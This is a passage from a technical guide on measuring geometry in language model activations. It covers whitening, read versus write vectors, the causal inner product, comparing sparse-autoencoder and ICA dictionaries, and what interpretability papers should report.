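The two features in the example have a cosine of 0.6 between their write vectors, −0.6 between their read vectors, and 0 between their directions in whitened space. All three values are correct, but each compares a different pair of vectors.

Cain measured how much such changes matter in trained networks. He applied an invertible matrix to the activations of one hidden layer and compensated for it in the next layer's weights, so the predictions stayed the same. He then compared the cosine similarities between activations, and the ten nearest neighbours of each activation, before and after the change.

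| Network and data | Mean change in cosine | Jaccard overlap of neighbours | Neighbours kept, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.133 | 0.72 | about 8.4 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.72 | about 8.4 |
| Same convolutional network, κ = 20 | 0.081 | 0.63 | about 7.7 |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. An overlap of 0.72 corresponds to replacing about 16% of the neighbours, not 28% as Cain interprets it. The condition number κ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest. At κ = 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of activations.

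A transformer's residual stream has less freedom to change coordinates than these small networks do, but whitening is a large change of coordinates regardless of that freedom. In Cain's digits network, the eigenvalues he used for whitening ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so κ is about 49, more than twice the value in the last row. (Cain didn't subtract the mean, so he whitened the second-moment matrix rather than the covariance.) A cosine measured before whitening therefore can't be used even as a rough estimate of the cosine after whitening, or vice versa.

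Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them intact. The table gives a selection:

| Change of coordinates | Measurements that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank of the centered activations, canonical correlations |
| Rotation, uniform scaling, plus a shift | Cosines between directions, participation ratio, nearest neighbours by distance |
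| Rotation, plus a shift | Lengths, distances, squared reconstruction error |

FVU belongs in the middle row, because uniform scaling changes the error and the variance by the same factor.

Whether cosine similarity is meaningful also depends on where in the model the analyst takes the activations. Attention depends only on inner products between queries and keys, so in a model without position-dependent rotations, multiplying all of one head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose of that matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues show that the position encoding used in most recent models limits these transformations but doesn't rule them all out. They suggest measuring instead how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one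 key replaced the other. These transformations don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust cosines there.

### A metric from the output vocabulary

An alternative to the covariance of activations comes from the way the model produces its output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the final step, in which the probability of token y is proportional to

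exp(λ · γ(y))

where λ is the final activation for the context and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by A⁻ᵀ, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine which directions count as perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to place contexts and tokens in a shared space.

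Park and colleagues settle the question with an assumption about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. English or French and male or female are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Separable concepts should be perpendicular. If their values are also uncorrelated across tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, one suitable choice is the causal inner product

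γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. This equals the ordinary inner product after whitening the unembedding vectors, the form that *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses to test whether a model represents pairs of concepts separately.

An average of differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") is a read vector, because the inner product of each difference with λ gives the log odds of one word against the other. Park and colleagues multiply this read vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get the write vector. ICA instead multiplies the read vector by Σ, the covariance of the activations. The two rules agree on every direction only if Σ is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹.

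If most of the French text in a corpus is about men, Σ contains that correlation, and multiplying a read vector for French by Σ will mix in some of the male direction. The causal inner product avoids this because it doesn't depend on the corpus, but it gives a rare token as much weight as a common one and ignores how the activations vary.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B. In one test, they added the write vector for male-to-female to the final activation for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. Across 15 such contexts, the same vector had little effect on capitalisation. Most pairs of separable concepts had nearly perpendicular directions under the causal inner product. Surprisingly, most also did under the ordinary inner product in LLaMA-2-7B, though not in Gemma-2B.

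Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular. Using the method of a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, they found the same right angles for categories made of random words, for untrained unembedding vectors, and for joy and sadness, which ought to be opposites. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. With more tokens, random directions have a typical cosine of only 1/√d, or about 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

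This objection is a convincing reason not to treat right angles as evidence that the metric captures meaning. The steering test doesn't fully answer it. At the final layer, the change in the log odds of "queen" against "king" is exactly proportional to the causal inner product between the concept's read vector and the difference between the two words, so much of that test measures the same angles again. The evidence for the read vectors is more independent, because a French-to-Spanish direction built only from word pairs separated contexts from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction didn't.

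The causal inner product isn't unique either. Its assumptions leave d free parameters, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest values without a principle to justify them. They also didn't extend it to intermediate layers, where most ICA and SAE work takes place. An analyst can still use Σ at those layers, but the resulting angles depend on the chosen text and metric.

### Comparing two dictionaries

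To compare dictionaries from different preprocessing pipelines, the analyst should first translate both into one space, usually that of the original activations. For an SAE trained on whitened data, this means applying W⁻¹ to the decoder columns. Skipping this step after PCA whitening makes the comparison meaningless, because one vector's first coordinate corresponds to a principal component and the other's to a residual stream dimension. Per-token normalisation matters less because it leaves the feature directions unchanged.

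The analyst should then compare decoder columns with ICA write vectors, and encoder rows with read vectors. In the two-feature example, even a perfect match would score only 0.8 if the analyst compared a read vector with a write vector.

A cosine threshold also means different things in different spaces. Two unit decoder directions that each have a coefficient of 0.85 on PC1 have a cosine of 0.72 even if their other parts are perpendicular, which is enough to pass Delisle and Tan's threshold of 0.7. Whitening would shrink the PC1 part and could reduce the cosine to nearly zero, so matches are worth reporting in both spaces.

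Another option is to run both dictionaries on the same tokens and correlate their scores. These correlations depend on the text but not on the coordinates. Two latents can have highly correlated scores but different decoder directions, so this only supplements the comparison of write vectors.

Two FVU reconstruction scores are comparable only if they are computed in the same space, on the same tokens and with the same mean. A mean from a different set of tokens can make the FVU misleadingly low, as it did for GPT-2's ordinary tokens.

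### What to report

Liu and Han's released fits are a good example of what to save. The saved record for each layer contains the mean, the whitening matrix, the rotation, the read and write vectors, the scores, and lists of which components settled. SAELens stores an SAE's training settings in a configuration file, but a setting such as "expected_average_only_in" specifies the scaling rule, not the constant it produced.

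For another researcher to reproduce and use a set of directions, a paper should report:

- the model, layer and exact point of measurement. For GPT-2's last layer, for example, a popular software library returns activations after the final LayerNorm, so Liu and Han had to extract the earlier values separately.
- the texts, passage length, number of tokens, and any tokens left out.
- the preprocessing steps in order, with the saved mean, scaling factors and whitening matrix, including ε and the number of dimensions kept.
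- whether each published direction is a read or a write vector, which space it belongs to, and what fixes its length and sign.
- for an SAE, where the biases enter, whether the weights already include the preprocessing, and whether TopK selects latents before or after any rescaling.
- for steering, the size of the added vector in original units, and whether it grows with the token's length.
- for every FVU, the space, the evaluation tokens, and the mean used for the variance.
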